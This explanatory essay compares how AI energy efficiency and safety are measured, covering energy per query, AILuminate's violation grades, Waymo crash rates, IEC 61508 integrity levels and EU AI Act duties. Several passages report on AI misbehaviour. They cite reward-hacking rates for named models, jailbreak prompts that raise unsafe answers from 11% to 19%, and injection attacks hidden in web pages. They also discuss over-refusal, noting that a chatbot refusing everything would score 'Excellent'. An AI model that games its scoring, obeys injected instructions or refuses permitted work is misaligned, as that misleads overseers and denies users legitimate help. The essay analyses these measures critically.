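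*Your Laptop Is the Least Efficient AI Data Centre* (Adolf, 2026) compares published energy figures for two chatbots. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, gave about 0.34 Wh for an average ChatGPT query, and Google gave 0.24 Wh for the median Gemini text prompt. Gemini's figure is about 30% lower, but that doesn't necessarily mean Gemini is 30% more efficient.

In a June position paper, *Evaluation of ML Resource Utilization Requires Model Life Cycle Assessment*, Fernandez, Na and colleagues (2026) argue against such comparisons. They say reported values are comparable only if they share a functional unit and system boundaries, meaning what the measurement includes. It isn't clear what work the two companies' chatbots were doing when they used that energy.

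The difference between an average and a median could account for the whole gap. If nine prompts use 0.2 Wh each and one uses 2 Wh, the median is 0.2 Wh and the average is 0.38 Wh.

The mix of work can matter even more. *Where Do the Joules Go?* (2026) reports that Qwen 3 32B used 95 joules per response on one kind of task and 2,192 joules on problem solving. Each token used somewhat more energy in problem solving, but most of the 23-fold difference came from longer responses. A company whose users ask for more problem solving will therefore have a higher average energy per response, even if its models and chips are as efficient as another company's.

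On the AI Energy Score leaderboard, SmolLM3-3B, a small model from Hugging Face, uses 18 Wh per 1,000 queries in text generation and 12,791 Wh in reasoning. It has five stars for text generation and one for reasoning. Fortune (2025) reported that in the project's tests, models with reasoning enabled used 30 times as much energy on average as models that lacked it or had it switched off. People turn reasoning on to solve harder problems, so the extra energy is wasted only where the simpler mode would also have solved the problem.

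Figures are also hard to compare when they don't count the same things. Fernandez and colleagues note that estimates of the water used by language models have differed by orders of magnitude, partly because only some included water used away from the data centre. A company could honestly disclose all its energy use and still publish a figure that can't be compared with a competitor's.

### General-purpose models against specialists

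A specialist model usually needs far less energy than a general one to do the same task. Luccioni and colleagues made the first systematic comparison, of 88 models on ten tasks. *The Compression Paradox in LLM Inference* (2026) reports that they found models fine-tuned for one task (trained further on examples of it) significantly more efficient than general-purpose generative models.

The AI Energy Score's figures are consistent with this. DistilBERT is a small language model that developers fine-tune for particular tasks. T5 is a family of Google models that can do many language tasks by generating text.

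| Model | Classifying text (Wh per 1,000 queries) | Finding answers in a passage |
|---|---|---|
| DistilBERT, a separate version for each task | 0.22 | 0.24 |
| T5-small | 2.22 | 20.64 |
| T5-11b | 27.79 | 178.13 |

The largest T5 uses about 126 times as much energy as the specialist on the first task and about 740 times as much on the second. A model's current purpose seems to affect its energy use more than its original purpose does. GPT-2 began as a general text generator, but a version fine-tuned to judge film reviews needs only 0.32 Wh.

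*Comparing energy consumption and accuracy in text classification inference* (2025) points to one reason for the difference. A general model must process instructions along with every text, while a specialist has already been trained for the task. The study counts that overhead against the general models, which seems fair because they can't do the task without the instructions.

The AI Energy Score doesn't record accuracy, however, so these ratios alone can't establish that T5 and DistilBERT deliver the same service. If one of them misclassified many more reviews, using a functional unit like FUEL's would narrow or widen the measured difference in energy use.

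The comparison also omits the energy used to train the specialist. Fernandez and colleagues propose a fuller calculation:

cost per unit = cost of one use + share of hardware manufacturing + (experiments + training) / number of uses

*Tug of Watts* (2026), a study of medical question answering, reports that fine-tuning took between 0.069 kWh for the smallest of 13 models and 2.752 kWh for the largest, Qwen3-14B. Replacing T5-11b with DistilBERT for text classification saves about 27.6 Wh per 1,000 queries, which would offset the most energy-intensive of those fine-tuning runs after about 100,000 queries and the least after about 2,500. This is only a rough estimate, because the medical models aren't review classifiers, and it leaves out failed experiments and the original training of all the models. But for any busy service, fine-tuning is unlikely to cancel the specialist's energy advantage.

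The functional unit can cover a mix of tasks, which addresses the possible objection that it is unfair to judge general models one task at a time when their purpose is to do many. The unit could be a month of one company's work, say 90,000 texts to classify and 10,000 to summarise. T5-11b would use about 2,850 Wh. DistilBERT and the specialised summariser with the lowest energy use on the leaderboard, at 0.78 Wh per 1,000 queries, would together use about 28 Wh. This compares one general model with a set of specialised ones, which is the choice the company faces. The result holds only for that mix of work, and the comparison no longer works if the company needs a task that no specialised model does.

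### What different measures put on top

Most of the newer measures differ less in how they record energy than in what they count as output.

| Measure | Output | Input |
|---|---|---|
| AI Energy Score | Queries answered, well or badly | Energy used by the graphics chips |
| CLEER | Tokens | Estimated energy, including servers and cooling |
| FUEL | Tokens that meet quality and speed requirements | Carbon emissions |
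| Intelligence per watt | Average accuracy | Average power |

CLEER, which the Sustainable AI Group released in September 2026, estimates the energy use of models such as Claude and GPT, which outsiders can't measure directly. It runs open models on known hardware and matches each closed model to the ones that behave most like it. The group found that the choice of model can change energy use more than 30-fold "for the same task". But according to the group's *CLEER Dashboard*, every model receives the same workload in tokens, so the figures mostly leave out how wordy each model is.

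That omission can be large. Newmoney's *Τεχνητή νοημοσύνη*, a Greek report on coverage by Bloomberg, cites Nidhal Jegham, leader of the CLEER team, as saying that Claude Sonnet may use nearly 60% more tokens than the larger Claude Opus. At 60% more tokens, Sonnet saves energy only if each of its tokens uses less than 62.5% of the energy of an Opus token. Lighter models still generally use less energy on comparable work, according to the same report, but by less than the per-token figures suggest.

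*Intelligence Per Watt* (2025), from Hazy Research, a laboratory at Stanford, proposed the metric of the same name to find out whether laptops could take over work from data centres. The laboratory's *From Minions to OpenJarvis* (2026) restates the metric as accuracy divided by average power draw. Earlier benchmarks measured accuracy, and MLPerf measured speed or energy, but none measured accuracy together with speed or energy for each pairing of model and chip on realistic work. Snorkel AI reports that intelligence per watt improved 5.3-fold between 2023 and 2025, in tests with a million real queries.

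Intelligence per watt divides accuracy by power, which is the rate at which a machine uses energy, not the total it uses. Suppose two laptops are equally accurate, but one draws 100 watts and takes ten seconds per answer, while the other draws 200 watts and takes two seconds. The first scores twice as high in intelligence per watt, even though it uses 1,000 joules per answer and the second uses 400. Power is the right thing to limit if the concern is an overheating laptop, but energy per correct answer would be a better measure if the concern is the electricity bill.

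Average accuracy also depends on the mix of questions chosen, as any suite's average does. In a ratio of accuracy to power, lower power can make up for lower accuracy. A model that is right 45% of the time at 50 watts scores higher than one that is right 90% of the time at 120 watts, but few people would choose the first model to answer their medical questions.

*MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark of 39 language models for German public administration, avoids the ratio by plotting performance against energy for each task and identifying the models that no other model beats on both. There are only two such models for topic extraction, Gemma2 2B and Gemma2 9B, and their energy use differs by a factor of 1.3, so the choice between them hardly matters. There are six for summarisation. The best of them, Mistral Large 3, scores 0.780 but uses 27 times as much energy as a model that scores 0.010 less. Whether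 the slightly better summaries justify the extra electricity depends on how the office uses them.

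## Safety measures for chatbots, vehicles and industrial control

A safety rate is similar to an efficiency figure, but it divides failures or harm, instead of energy, by the amount of use. Chatbots, driverless cars and industrial machines each have an established safety rate, but the rates differ in both the type of failure and the unit of use. Chatbot evaluators count forbidden answers per hundred test prompts, traffic researchers count crashes per million miles, and safety engineers count dangerous failures per hour.

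### Forbidden answers per hundred prompts

MLCommons, which runs MLPerf, also runs a safety benchmark for chatbots called AILuminate. Ghosh, Luger and colleagues (2025), in *AILuminate*, sort its hazards into 12 categories:

| Group | Categories |
|---|---|
| Physical | Violent crimes, sex-related crimes, child sexual exploitation, suicide and self-harm, indiscriminate weapons (such as nerve gas) |
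| Nonphysical | Nonviolent crimes, defamation, hate, privacy, intellectual property |
| Contextual | Sexual content, specialised advice (medical, legal, financial or electoral) |

Contextual hazards matter only in some products, so a company can leave out any of these categories that don't apply to its chatbot.

The official test has 12,000 secret prompts, 1,000 for each category. Some ask openly for something harmful, and others add a simple pretext, such as a claim to be a safety researcher. A panel of AI models compares each answer with written rules, and the score is the percentage of answers that break them. The rules cover what an answer contains, not what happens afterwards. Medical advice passes if it comes with a disclaimer, even if it is wrong.

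MLCommons then turns the percentage into a grade:

| Grade | Share of answers that break the rules |
|---|---|
| Excellent | 0.1% or less |
| Very Good | At most half the reference system's share |
| Good | Between 0.5 and 1.5 times the reference system's share |
| Fair | From 1.5 to just under 3 times |
| Poor | 3 times or more |

For the reference system, MLCommons takes the two models that do best on the test among those that anyone can download and that have fewer than 15 billion parameters, and uses the worse of their two scores. Only the "Excellent" grade has a fixed threshold, so a chatbot's grade can fall when small models improve, even if its own behavior hasn't changed.

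The same grade also covers different violation rates in different categories. In MLCommons' *English (US) official benchmark for general purpose AI chat model (V1.0)*, "Good" covers rates from 5.6% to 16.7% for hate and from 12.2% to 36.6% for indiscriminate weapons. A chatbot that broke the rules in 20% of its answers in both categories would get "Fair" for hate and "Good" for weapons. Few buyers would expect "Good" to allow forbidden answers to a third of the prompts about weapons. The true rates are probably lower, because the panel tends to call safe answers unsafe. Ghosh and colleagues expect this bias to affect the reference system too and so largely cancel out in the grades, but they warn that the remaining error can span more than one grade.

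MLCommons' *Benchmark for general-purpose AI chat model* lists official English grades for 15 systems, all from 2024. None is rated Excellent. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.5 Haiku, Gemma 2 9b and Phi 3.5 MoE are Very Good, while GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro are among eight that are Good. Two Mistral models are Fair, but both rise to Good with a filter on their output, so the grade depends on the whole product and not just the model. OLMo, an older model included as a control, is Poor. In *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026) found that eight downloadable models gave unsafe answers to 11% of a smaller set of prompts, and to 19% when the prompts used known tricks to get around safeguards.

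MLCommons limits AILuminate to general-purpose chat systems and to a single prompt and answer, so it can't detect harm that builds up over a long conversation. The French edition of MLCommons' *Benchmark for general-purpose AI chat model* warns that the tests have only "negative predictive power", meaning that they can reveal problems but can't establish that a system is safe. For example, a chatbot that gave no forbidden answers to the 1,000 prompts in one category could still give them to about 0.3% of similar prompts. The French results exclude models from xAI, Tencent and NVIDIA because their developers either prohibited benchmarking or asked MLCommons to omit the results.

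### Crashes per million miles

Waymo's updated figures cover 271.3 million miles driven by its driverless cars up to June 2026. The cars had 0.67 crashes with a reported injury per million miles, compared with 3.77 for human drivers in the same areas. For crashes with a serious injury or death, the rates were 0.01 and 0.21, which means the cars had about three such crashes where human drivers would have had about 58.

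The latest independent study is *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research body. The researchers had to deal with a difference in reporting. At the time, American rules required companies to report almost any contact involving a driverless car, while human drivers often don't report even crashes that injure someone. The researchers took 1,692 company reports from July 2021 to December 2024 and merged duplicates, which left 977 incidents. They removed about a quarter of these because the incident happened off public roads, wasn't really a crash or involved a car under human control. They then read the remaining descriptions to judge whether a reasonable person would have reported each incident to the police, and rated 22% as at least possibly reportable.

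Finally, they compared Waymo's reportable crashes in driverless operation with police records from the same cities and years, leaving out motorways because Waymo's driverless cars didn't use them at the time. Collision Repair Mag reports 64 crashes in almost 50 million Waymo miles and 900,509 in about 222 billion human-driven miles, or 1.28 and 4.06 crashes per million miles. Waymo's rate was therefore 68% lower overall. It was 76% lower in Phoenix, 71% lower in Los Angeles and only 35% lower in San Francisco. In Austin, it was 4% higher, but Waymo's cars had covered only about 555,000 miles there.

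Deciding what a reasonable person would report is subjective, but only very large errors of judgment would erase a threefold difference. The result also depends on which human drivers are used for comparison. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) acknowledges that people can be impaired, drowsy or distracted, so the result doesn't establish that Waymo's cars are safer than a sober and attentive driver.

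Waymo and IIHS differ most on San Francisco, where Waymo reports 90% fewer injury crashes than human drivers and IIHS found 35% fewer police-reportable ones. The studies cover different periods and different kinds of crash. Waymo also raises the human injury rate to allow for unreported crashes and adjusts it for the parts of the city where its cars drive most, while IIHS used figures for the whole urban area. Both approaches are defensible and show Waymo with fewer crashes than human drivers, but the size of its advantage depends heavily on the comparison group.

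Even when systems do the same job, a shared unit doesn't guarantee that they can be compared. Axios' *Waymo robotaxis show lower crash rates* (2026) reports that Waymo is the only major American robotaxi company that voluntarily publishes its driverless mileage. Other companies must report crashes but not miles, so nobody can calculate their crash rates. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) compares the mix of crash types instead, which doesn't require mileage. It can therefore include every company, but it can't show which one crashes least.

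### Dangerous failures per hour

Industrial engineers have a measure that applies to many kinds of machine. IEC 61508, a standard from the International Electrotechnical Commission, covers electrical and programmable safety systems. It rates safety functions, which are specific protective actions such as stopping a robot arm when a worker reaches into its enclosure. If a machine needs the function continuously or more than about once a year, the measure is the probability of a dangerous failure per hour. The standard divides this into four safety integrity levels, or SILs:

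| Level | Probability of dangerous failure per hour | Equivalent to one failure in |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 10^(−6) to 10^(−5) | 100,000 to 1 million hours |
| SIL 2 | 10^(−7) to 10^(−6) | 1 million to 10 million hours |
| SIL 3 | 10^(−8) to 10^(−7) | 10 million to 100 million hours |
| SIL 4 | 10^(−9) to 10^(−8) | 100 million to 1 billion hours |

Some safety functions, such as closing an emergency shut-off valve, may not be needed for years. For these, the standard uses the probability that the function fails when needed, which ranges from 1–10% at SIL 1 down to 0.001–0.01% at SIL 4.

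Engineers choose the level based on a hazard analysis rather than always aiming for the highest. They estimate what could go wrong, how often and how badly it could hurt someone, and decide how much risk is tolerable. Suppose the tolerable risk from a factory's robot arm is one serious injury per 20 million hours, and one in ten failures to stop the arm would seriously injure someone. The stopping function may then fail at most once in 2 million hours, a probability of 5 × 10^(−7) per hour, which requires SIL 2. If the same sensor is used on a press where every failure would kill someone, and the tolerable risk is one death per 50 million hours, the limit is 2 × 10^(−8) per hour, which requires SIL 3.

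The standard therefore uses a common unit, but the result depends on the safety function being assessed, just as the result of Geach's "the square of" depends on the number being squared. Two SIL 2 functions are about equally reliable, but the machines they protect may not be equally safe, because one function's failure may have much worse consequences than the other's.

The failure rates also cover only random hardware faults, such as a relay wearing out. A software fault causes the same error whenever the same conditions recur, so for software the standard prescribes design and testing methods that become stricter at higher levels. A failure rate for a car's chips doesn't show whether its neural network can recognise a person in a wheelchair.

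### Converting to a rate per hour

Multiplying a car's crash rate per mile by its average speed gives its crash rate per hour. A car that has one injury crash per million miles and averages 30 miles an hour has 30 injury crashes per million hours, or 3 per 100,000 hours.

This is three times the upper limit of SIL 1, but it doesn't mean the car fails the standard, because the two numbers count different events, even though they share a unit. A SIL applies to one safety function, such as emergency braking, and a dangerous failure of the brakes injures nobody if the road is clear. The crash rate counts injuries from any cause, including other drivers' mistakes.

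Hours can also be the wrong measure of use. For a taxi, a passenger-mile is a better functional unit, because an hourly crash rate depends on speed. If the car averaged 15 miles an hour and still had one injury crash per million miles, its hourly rate would halve, although passengers would face the same risk on each trip. Time between failures, on which METR based its estimate for Tesla, also depends on speed.

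A chatbot's violation rate needs much more information before it can become a rate of harm. Here is a calculation with invented numbers:

| Step | Assumption | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations | | 1,000,000 |
| Requests for something hazardous | 1 in 1,000 conversations | 1,000 |
| Forbidden answers | 5% of those requests | 50 |
| Injuries that wouldn't have happened otherwise | 1 in 1,000 forbidden answers | 0.05 |

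If a conversation lasts six minutes, a million of them take 100,000 hours, and the injury rate is 5 per 10 million hours. The chatbot then appears 60 times as safe as the car. But only the 5% comes from AILuminate, which measures it on artificial prompts. If one forbidden answer in ten led to an injury, the chatbot would appear more dangerous than the car. If only one in 100,000 did, it would appear 6,000 times as safe. The share of forbidden answers that lead to injury is especially hard to check, because many people who get one would have found the information elsewhere or would never have acted on it.

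Even an accurate count of injuries would leave out severity. One forbidden answer might lead to a bruise and another to a mass poisoning, while a defamatory answer may ruin a career without physically injuring anyone. Ghosh and colleagues define a hazard as a possible source of harm, and risk as a combination of the likelihood and severity of harm. They developed their categories to classify hazardous content, not to assess the risk of actual harm.

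### Deaths, injuries and money

A more direct approach is to measure every system by the harm it causes and vary only the unit of use. Deaths per million passenger-miles would suit a taxi, and deaths per million medical questions would suit a chatbot that gives health advice. The case for this is strong because a death matters as much to the victim's family whether a car or a chatbot caused it. Governments also already put a monetary value on preventing a death when they decide which roads to improve. A regulator that has to choose between making taxis safer and making chatbots safer on one budget can compare the lives each option would save, without deciding whether driving and conversation are comparable.

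Insurers already measure harm in money. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) cites a study of 25.3 million Waymo miles that found 88% fewer property-damage claims and 92% fewer bodily-injury claims than for drivers overall. The reductions were 86% and 90% when compared with recent cars that had modern driver-assistance systems. These percentages refer to the number of claims, not their cost, but an insurer could record payouts for a taxi company and a chatbot company in the same accounts.

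Someone would still have to choose between total harm and harm per unit of use, which can move in opposite directions. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) estimates that incidents involving autonomous vehicles in the United States fell from 9.4 to 5.4 per million miles between 2024 and 2025, while the miles driven grew 3.3-fold. The total number of incidents therefore nearly doubled. A passenger choosing how to get home would want the rate, while a hospital planning its emergency department would want the total.

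The definition of an incident matters just as much. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) calculates a rate of 1.67 incidents per million autonomous miles, close to the 2.1 police-reported crashes per million miles for American drivers. It warns against reading much into the similarity, because its incidents include near misses and software anomalies that no human driver would report to the police. Its rate also combines incidents from several jurisdictions with miles driven only in California. Deaths are much harder to exclude by changing the definition of an incident.

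However, deaths and serious injuries are rare, which makes them hard to use for comparisons. *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026) puts the rate for American drivers at about 1.1 to 1.4 fatal crashes per 100 million miles. At that rate, human drivers would have three or four fatal crashes over the 271.3 million miles that Waymo had covered by June 2026. Even a record of no fatal crashes over that distance would be only fairly good evidence that a fleet had a lower rate than human drivers, because a fleet with the human rate would have a 2–5% chance of the same record.

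Counting past deaths does not measure the risk of catastrophes that have never happened. Suppose a chatbot has a one-in-a-million chance each year of helping someone kill 10 million people. Its expected toll is ten deaths a year, the same as for a taxi fleet that kills ten people every year. In a given year, records would show ten deaths for the taxis and almost certainly none for the chatbot. Many people would also consider the chatbot's risk worse because it could destroy a whole society, a difference that expected deaths do not measure.

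Safety engineers face a similar problem at SIL 4, since nobody can run a machine for a billion hours, or about 114,000 years, to see whether it fails. Instead, they test the components and use the results to calculate how often the whole system should fail. This works because they know how the components combine to cause a failure. Nobody has a comparable model of how a chatbot's answers, a user's skill and the rest of the world combine to cause a mass killing.

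Adding different harms together also requires value judgments. Suppose one system causes a death each year and another causes $5 million in fraud losses. The first does more harm if preventing a death is worth $10 million, but the second does if it's worth $3 million. More data about the two systems can't determine that value. Scoring harms without dollar values still requires a judgment about their relative importance. AILuminate's overall grade uses 1,000 prompts per category and counts every forbidden answer equally, so a libel counts as much as instructions for making nerve gas. MLCommons also publishes a grade for each category, which lets buyers apply their own priorities.

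### Whether safety scores only measure capability

Safety scores may also rise simply because models become more capable. In *Safetywashing* (2024), Ren, Basart and colleagues combined several capability benchmarks into one score for each of dozens of language models, then checked how closely that score correlated with the models' results on safety benchmarks. Many of the correlations were high, including those for tests of truthfulness and moral knowledge. Correlations for tests of social bias were mostly weaker. For tests of dangerous knowledge, the correlation was negative because more capable models knew more about weapons. The researchers worried that companies could present gains in general capability as progress in safety, a practice they called safetywashing.

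A safety measure can correlate strongly with capability and still be sound. A driverless taxi that fails to detect a cyclist is both less capable and less safe, so we should expect better driving systems to crash less. A strong correlation is more of a concern for chatbots, because being able to explain chemistry is different from refusing to help a poisoner. Whether capability should raise a safety score therefore depends on the system's function and the hazard.

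Evidence since 2024 suggests that capability doesn't determine safety in language models. PropensityBench reports a correlation of about 0.10 between safety and Arena ratings. In AILuminate, Llama 3.1 405B has the same grade as the 8-billion-parameter version and a lower grade than Gemma 2 9b, which has a forty-fifth as many parameters. A lack of ability can also make a system look safe. When Ghosh and colleagues tried tests that combined images with text, some models appeared "safe by accident" because they had misinterpreted the request.

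Results from December 2026 are harder to interpret. Gray Swan (2026), an AI security company, launched a public tracker with 17 benchmarks on topics from biological weapons to data protection. One measures reward hacking, which means exploiting a flaw in a task's scoring instead of doing the task. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports reward hacking rates of 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, 4.1% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, 50.9% for xAI's Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.8 Flash.

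Models from OpenAI and Anthropic took the top seven places for avoiding reward hacking, and the two companies' models had also led Epoch's index in September. This could mean that capability reduces cheating, or that the developers who spend most on capability also spend most on preventing cheating. Two of Google's Gemini 4 models, however, took the top places for resisting malicious instructions hidden in web pages and documents. Attackers succeeded against them 2.3% and 2.5% of the time within 15 attempts, compared with 94.3% for an NVIDIA model. A single safety ranking would therefore depend on how much weight each danger received.

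### When too much is also a fault

The established measures for chatbots and machines don't penalise excessive caution. A chatbot that refused every request would break none of AILuminate's rules and would get "Excellent". IEC 61508's failure rate counts only dangerous failures, so it would ignore a robot arm's needless stops even if they were frequent enough to make the arm useless. Maple and colleagues write that "a system that does nothing is vacuously safe". Crashes per mile give some protection against this, because a taxi that never drives has no crash rate. Overcautious driving can also cause crashes, for instance if a taxi brakes so often that other cars run into it. Teoh and colleagues found no sign of this overall, since other vehicles rear-ended Waymo's cars 40% less often than they rear-ended human drivers.

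Scale AI's *Fortress*, a chatbot benchmark on threats to public safety, pairs each malicious prompt with a harmless one on a similar subject. One score measures how much dangerous help a model gives, and another measures how often it refuses the harmless requests. Lower is better on both. But the leaderboard ranks models by the danger score alone and shows the refusal score in brackets, so a chatbot that refused everything would come first.

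*Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, which dates from February 2026, offers a formula for tendencies that can be either too weak or too strong. One of its examples asks a system to choose between $10 for certain, a 50% chance of $30 and a 1% chance of $500. On average these are worth $10, $15 and $5, so the second option is best. An overcautious system will take the certain $10, and a reckless one will gamble on the $500. The right choice therefore requires a level of risk aversion within a certain band:

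chance of success = A × σ(slope × (tendency − lower limit)) × σ(slope × (upper limit − tendency))

Here σ is the same S-shaped curve that Epoch and METR use. One σ falls when the tendency is too weak, and the other when it is too strong. A is a scaling factor that makes success certain in the middle of the band. The proposal also makes the slope steeper when the band is narrow.

For the choice between gambles, the band runs from −3 to 1, where higher numbers mean more risk aversion. With a starting slope of 1, the formula gives these results:

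| Risk aversion | Chance of the right choice |
|---|---|
| −4 | 17% |
| −3 | 54% |
| −1 | 100% |
| 1 | 54% |
| 3 | 4% |

If the upper limit is infinite, the second σ equals 1 and the formula becomes the ordinary curve for ability. "Higher is better" is therefore a special case that applies when no amount of the measured quality is too much.

The acceptable range for a measured trait depends on the task. Suppose a system that likes red must choose between a red pot of money and a blue one. If the red pot holds $100 and the blue one $101, even a slight preference for red could lead it to choose wrongly. If the blue pot holds $200, the system can have a much stronger preference and still choose correctly. Risk aversion could similarly be measured on one scale for all systems, with different acceptable ranges for a taxi and for a program that looks for new drugs. The scale would show which system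 was more cautious, but judging whether either was too cautious would require knowing its function.

The researchers tested the formula on twelve language models and four tendencies: preferring red or blue, avoiding risk, being introverted or extraverted, and answering questions beyond one's knowledge. For each tendency, they wrote about 250 easy questions, so that mistakes would reflect the tendency more than a lack of ability. They then instructed the models to lean one way or the other, to different degrees. In most cases the measured tendency followed the instruction closely, with correlations of 0.9 or more. One exception was a model that hardly changed when told to be more introverted or extraverted, with a correlation of 0.12.

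Knowing the tendencies helped only a little to predict results on other tests. The researchers added them to ADeLe's 18 demands and tried to predict which questions each model would get right on six existing benchmarks. When they held out a whole benchmark, AUROC rose by 0.019 on average and improved for 10 of the 12 models. On familiar benchmarks, the gain was 0.0015, too small to distinguish from chance. The researchers expect tendencies to matter more when systems work independently for long periods or deal with other people, but they haven't tested this. They also haven't applied the formula to deception or willingness to cause harm, where the safe band may have no lower limit.

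## The EU AI Act: intended purpose and computing power as tests

How cautious a system should be depends on its function, and so do many of its legal duties under the European Union's AI Act. The Act became law in 2024, and the EU amended it in July 2026. According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), the Act regulates AI systems by the risks they pose and general-purpose models by their capabilities. In practice, the test for systems is mostly the company's intended use, while the test for models starts with the amount of computation used to train them.

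### A tool that screens job applicants

An annex to the Act lists high-risk uses of AI. Shumaker's *Council Gives Final Green Light to the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's summary, names recruitment, credit scoring and law enforcement among them. A small statistical model and a huge neural network fall under the same rules if both are sold for ranking job applicants. The Act goes by the purpose that the provider (the company that puts the system on the market) states in its instructions, advertising and technical documents.

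Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to have "an appropriate level of accuracy". Under Recital 74, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, that level depends on the system's intended purpose and the state of the art. The provider must state in the instructions how accurate the system is and which metrics it used. Article 15 sets no minimum accuracy and names no metric, and it asks the European Commission only to encourage the development of benchmarks. Article 9 requires the provider to set metrics and thresholds that suit the intended purpose, then test the system against them. For recruitment tools, the provider also assesses whether its own product complies.

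The provider's choice of metric can make a large difference. Suppose 1,000 people apply for jobs and 50 of them are suitable. The tool shortlists 100 people, including 40 of the suitable ones.

| Metric | The tool | Rejecting everyone |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all decisions that are correct | 93% | 95% |
| Share of suitable applicants shortlisted | 80% | 0% |
| Share of the shortlist that is suitable | 40% | no shortlist |

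By the first metric, the tool does worse than a program that rejects every application. An employer might still want it because of its result on the second metric, but that result can hide differences between groups. If 30 of the suitable applicants are men and 20 are women, the tool could find 28 of the men (93%) but only 12 of the women (60%). The Act treats bias as a separate risk from inaccuracy. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amends the Act, allows providers to process sensitive personal data, such as ethnic origin, when they can't detect or correct bias without it.

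*Effective Implementation of Requirements for High Risk AI Systems* (2025), from the Brussels think tank CERRE, calls the law's broad scope a central challenge because high-risk systems use many techniques for many purposes. That is a good reason not to write one accuracy figure into the law. But two screening tools with the same function may then come with figures that nobody can compare, because one provider reports the first metric in the table and the other reports the second.

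### A large language model

The developer of a large language model has duties even if nobody uses the model for recruitment. The Act defines a general-purpose model as one that can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. Its developer must document it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. According to The Star's *AI models with systemic risks given pointers on how to comply* (2025), developers of models that pose "systemic risk" must also evaluate them, assess and reduce their risks, test them with adversarial attacks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft.

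Article 51 puts a model in this class if it has "high impact capabilities". Recital 111 describes these as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The law presumes that a model has them if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations, which are single arithmetic steps such as a multiplication.

For an ordinary language model, a common estimate of the computation used in training is

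operations ≈ 6 × number of parameters × number of tokens

Training a model with 200 billion parameters on 8 trillion tokens takes about 9.6 × 10^24 operations, just under the threshold. But Recital 111 also includes the computation used for fine-tuning and for generating synthetic training data. If these add 10^24 operations, the total is 1.06 × 10^25, which is over the threshold.

The Commission can also designate a model below the computing-power threshold. Prighter's *Annex XIII* reproduces some of the criteria, including the number of parameters, the amount of training data and the kinds of input and output. Recital 111 adds the number of users, the model's autonomy and the tools it can use. These criteria have no common unit, and the law gives no weights for combining them, so the Commission has to make an overall judgment.

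Under the Act, computation matters only for general-purpose models, and whether a model is general-purpose depends partly on what it can do. The Commission's 2025 guidelines give the example of a model trained with 10^24 operations solely to transcribe speech. That is ten times the amount the guidelines use as a rough sign of a general-purpose model, but this model doesn't count as one because it does only a narrow set of tasks.

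Crossing the threshold obliges the developer to evaluate the model, but it doesn't give the model a safety score. The developer largely chooses how to do the evaluation. *Paradigms of AI Evaluation* (Burden, Tešić and colleagues, 2025) points out that the Act uses "evaluation" to mean measuring capabilities in Article 51 and identifying risks in Article 55. A method that works well for one may work poorly for the other.

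### A screening tool built on a language model

Suppose a recruitment company builds its screening tool on another firm's language model. The recruitment company is the provider of a high-risk system and has to measure how well the finished tool screens applicants. The model's developer has to evaluate systemic risks, such as help with biological weapons. Neither result can replace the other, and an employer can't determine from the number of operations used in training whether the tool overlooks qualified women.

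| | Stand-alone screening tool | Large language model | Screening tool built on the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| What triggers the duties | Intended use in recruitment | Generality, with more duties above 10^25 operations or after designation | Intended use for the tool, generality and computation for the model |
| What the company must measure | Accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity | Systemic risks, if the model is in that class | Each company measures its own part |
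| Who chooses the metric | The tool's provider | Lawmakers chose computation; the developer chooses most evaluations | The tool's provider for screening, the model's developer for systemic risk |
| Who supervises | A national authority | The Commission | Depends on who owns the two companies |

The recruitment company needs information from the developer to do its part. The Digital Omnibus requires the two to agree in writing on what information, technical access and other help the developer will provide. Suppliers of free and open-source tools are exempt, but suppliers of general-purpose models are not, even if their models are open.

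An employer might instead use a general chatbot to rank applicants. This changes the chatbot's purpose and makes the employer the provider of a high-risk system. The chatbot's original provider must then supply technical documents, describe known limitations and give access for testing. The original provider can avoid this by clearly stating in advance that customers must not turn its chatbot into a high-risk system. In that case, the employer must still show that the tool is accurate, but has less information for doing so.

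Fine-tuning the model on old job applications would rarely make the recruitment company responsible for the model as well. Under the Commission's guidelines, that normally happens only if the modification takes more than a third of the computation used to train the original. If the original took 3 × 10^25 operations to train, the company would have to use more than 10^25 operations for fine-tuning.

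If one firm makes both the model and the screening tool, the Commission's AI Office supervises both. If unrelated firms make them, a national authority supervises the tool and the Commission supervises the model. The same screening tool can therefore have a different supervisor depending on who makes it, although the applicants it screens face the same risks.

### Do general-purpose models have a target to test against?

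In *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* (2026, first appeared June 2025), Wang, Selbst and colleagues defend treating the two kinds of AI differently. They argue that task-specific systems have "self-evident targets" for evaluation. Developers train such a system to predict a known outcome, so evaluators can hold back some of the data and check how often the system's predictions on it are correct. Evaluators also know what inputs the system will receive, and others can repeat the test.

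A language model has no such target, so evaluators test general capabilities such as reasoning, as Hernández-Orallo recommended. Wang and colleagues think these tests are often weakly linked to real work, because the test questions rarely resemble what users ask for and because prompting or fine-tuning can change a model's behavior a lot. The harms also differ by use: unsuitable content in children's stories, invented citations in legal drafting, and security flaws in code. A rule about the model itself can't reflect these details, so regulators must rely on technical properties such as size and computation.

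The right outcome to test a screening tool against isn't obvious. If the known outcomes are past recruiters' decisions, the test measures agreement with those recruiters, including their prejudices. If the outcome is later performance at work, the data cover only people who got the job. General-purpose models can also be evaluated. Models that score higher on one test tend to score higher on others, and ADeLe's ratings predicted success on new benchmarks clearly better than chance. But these results don't show how a model will rank applicants once a recruitment company has written its own instructions for it, so the tool needs its own test.

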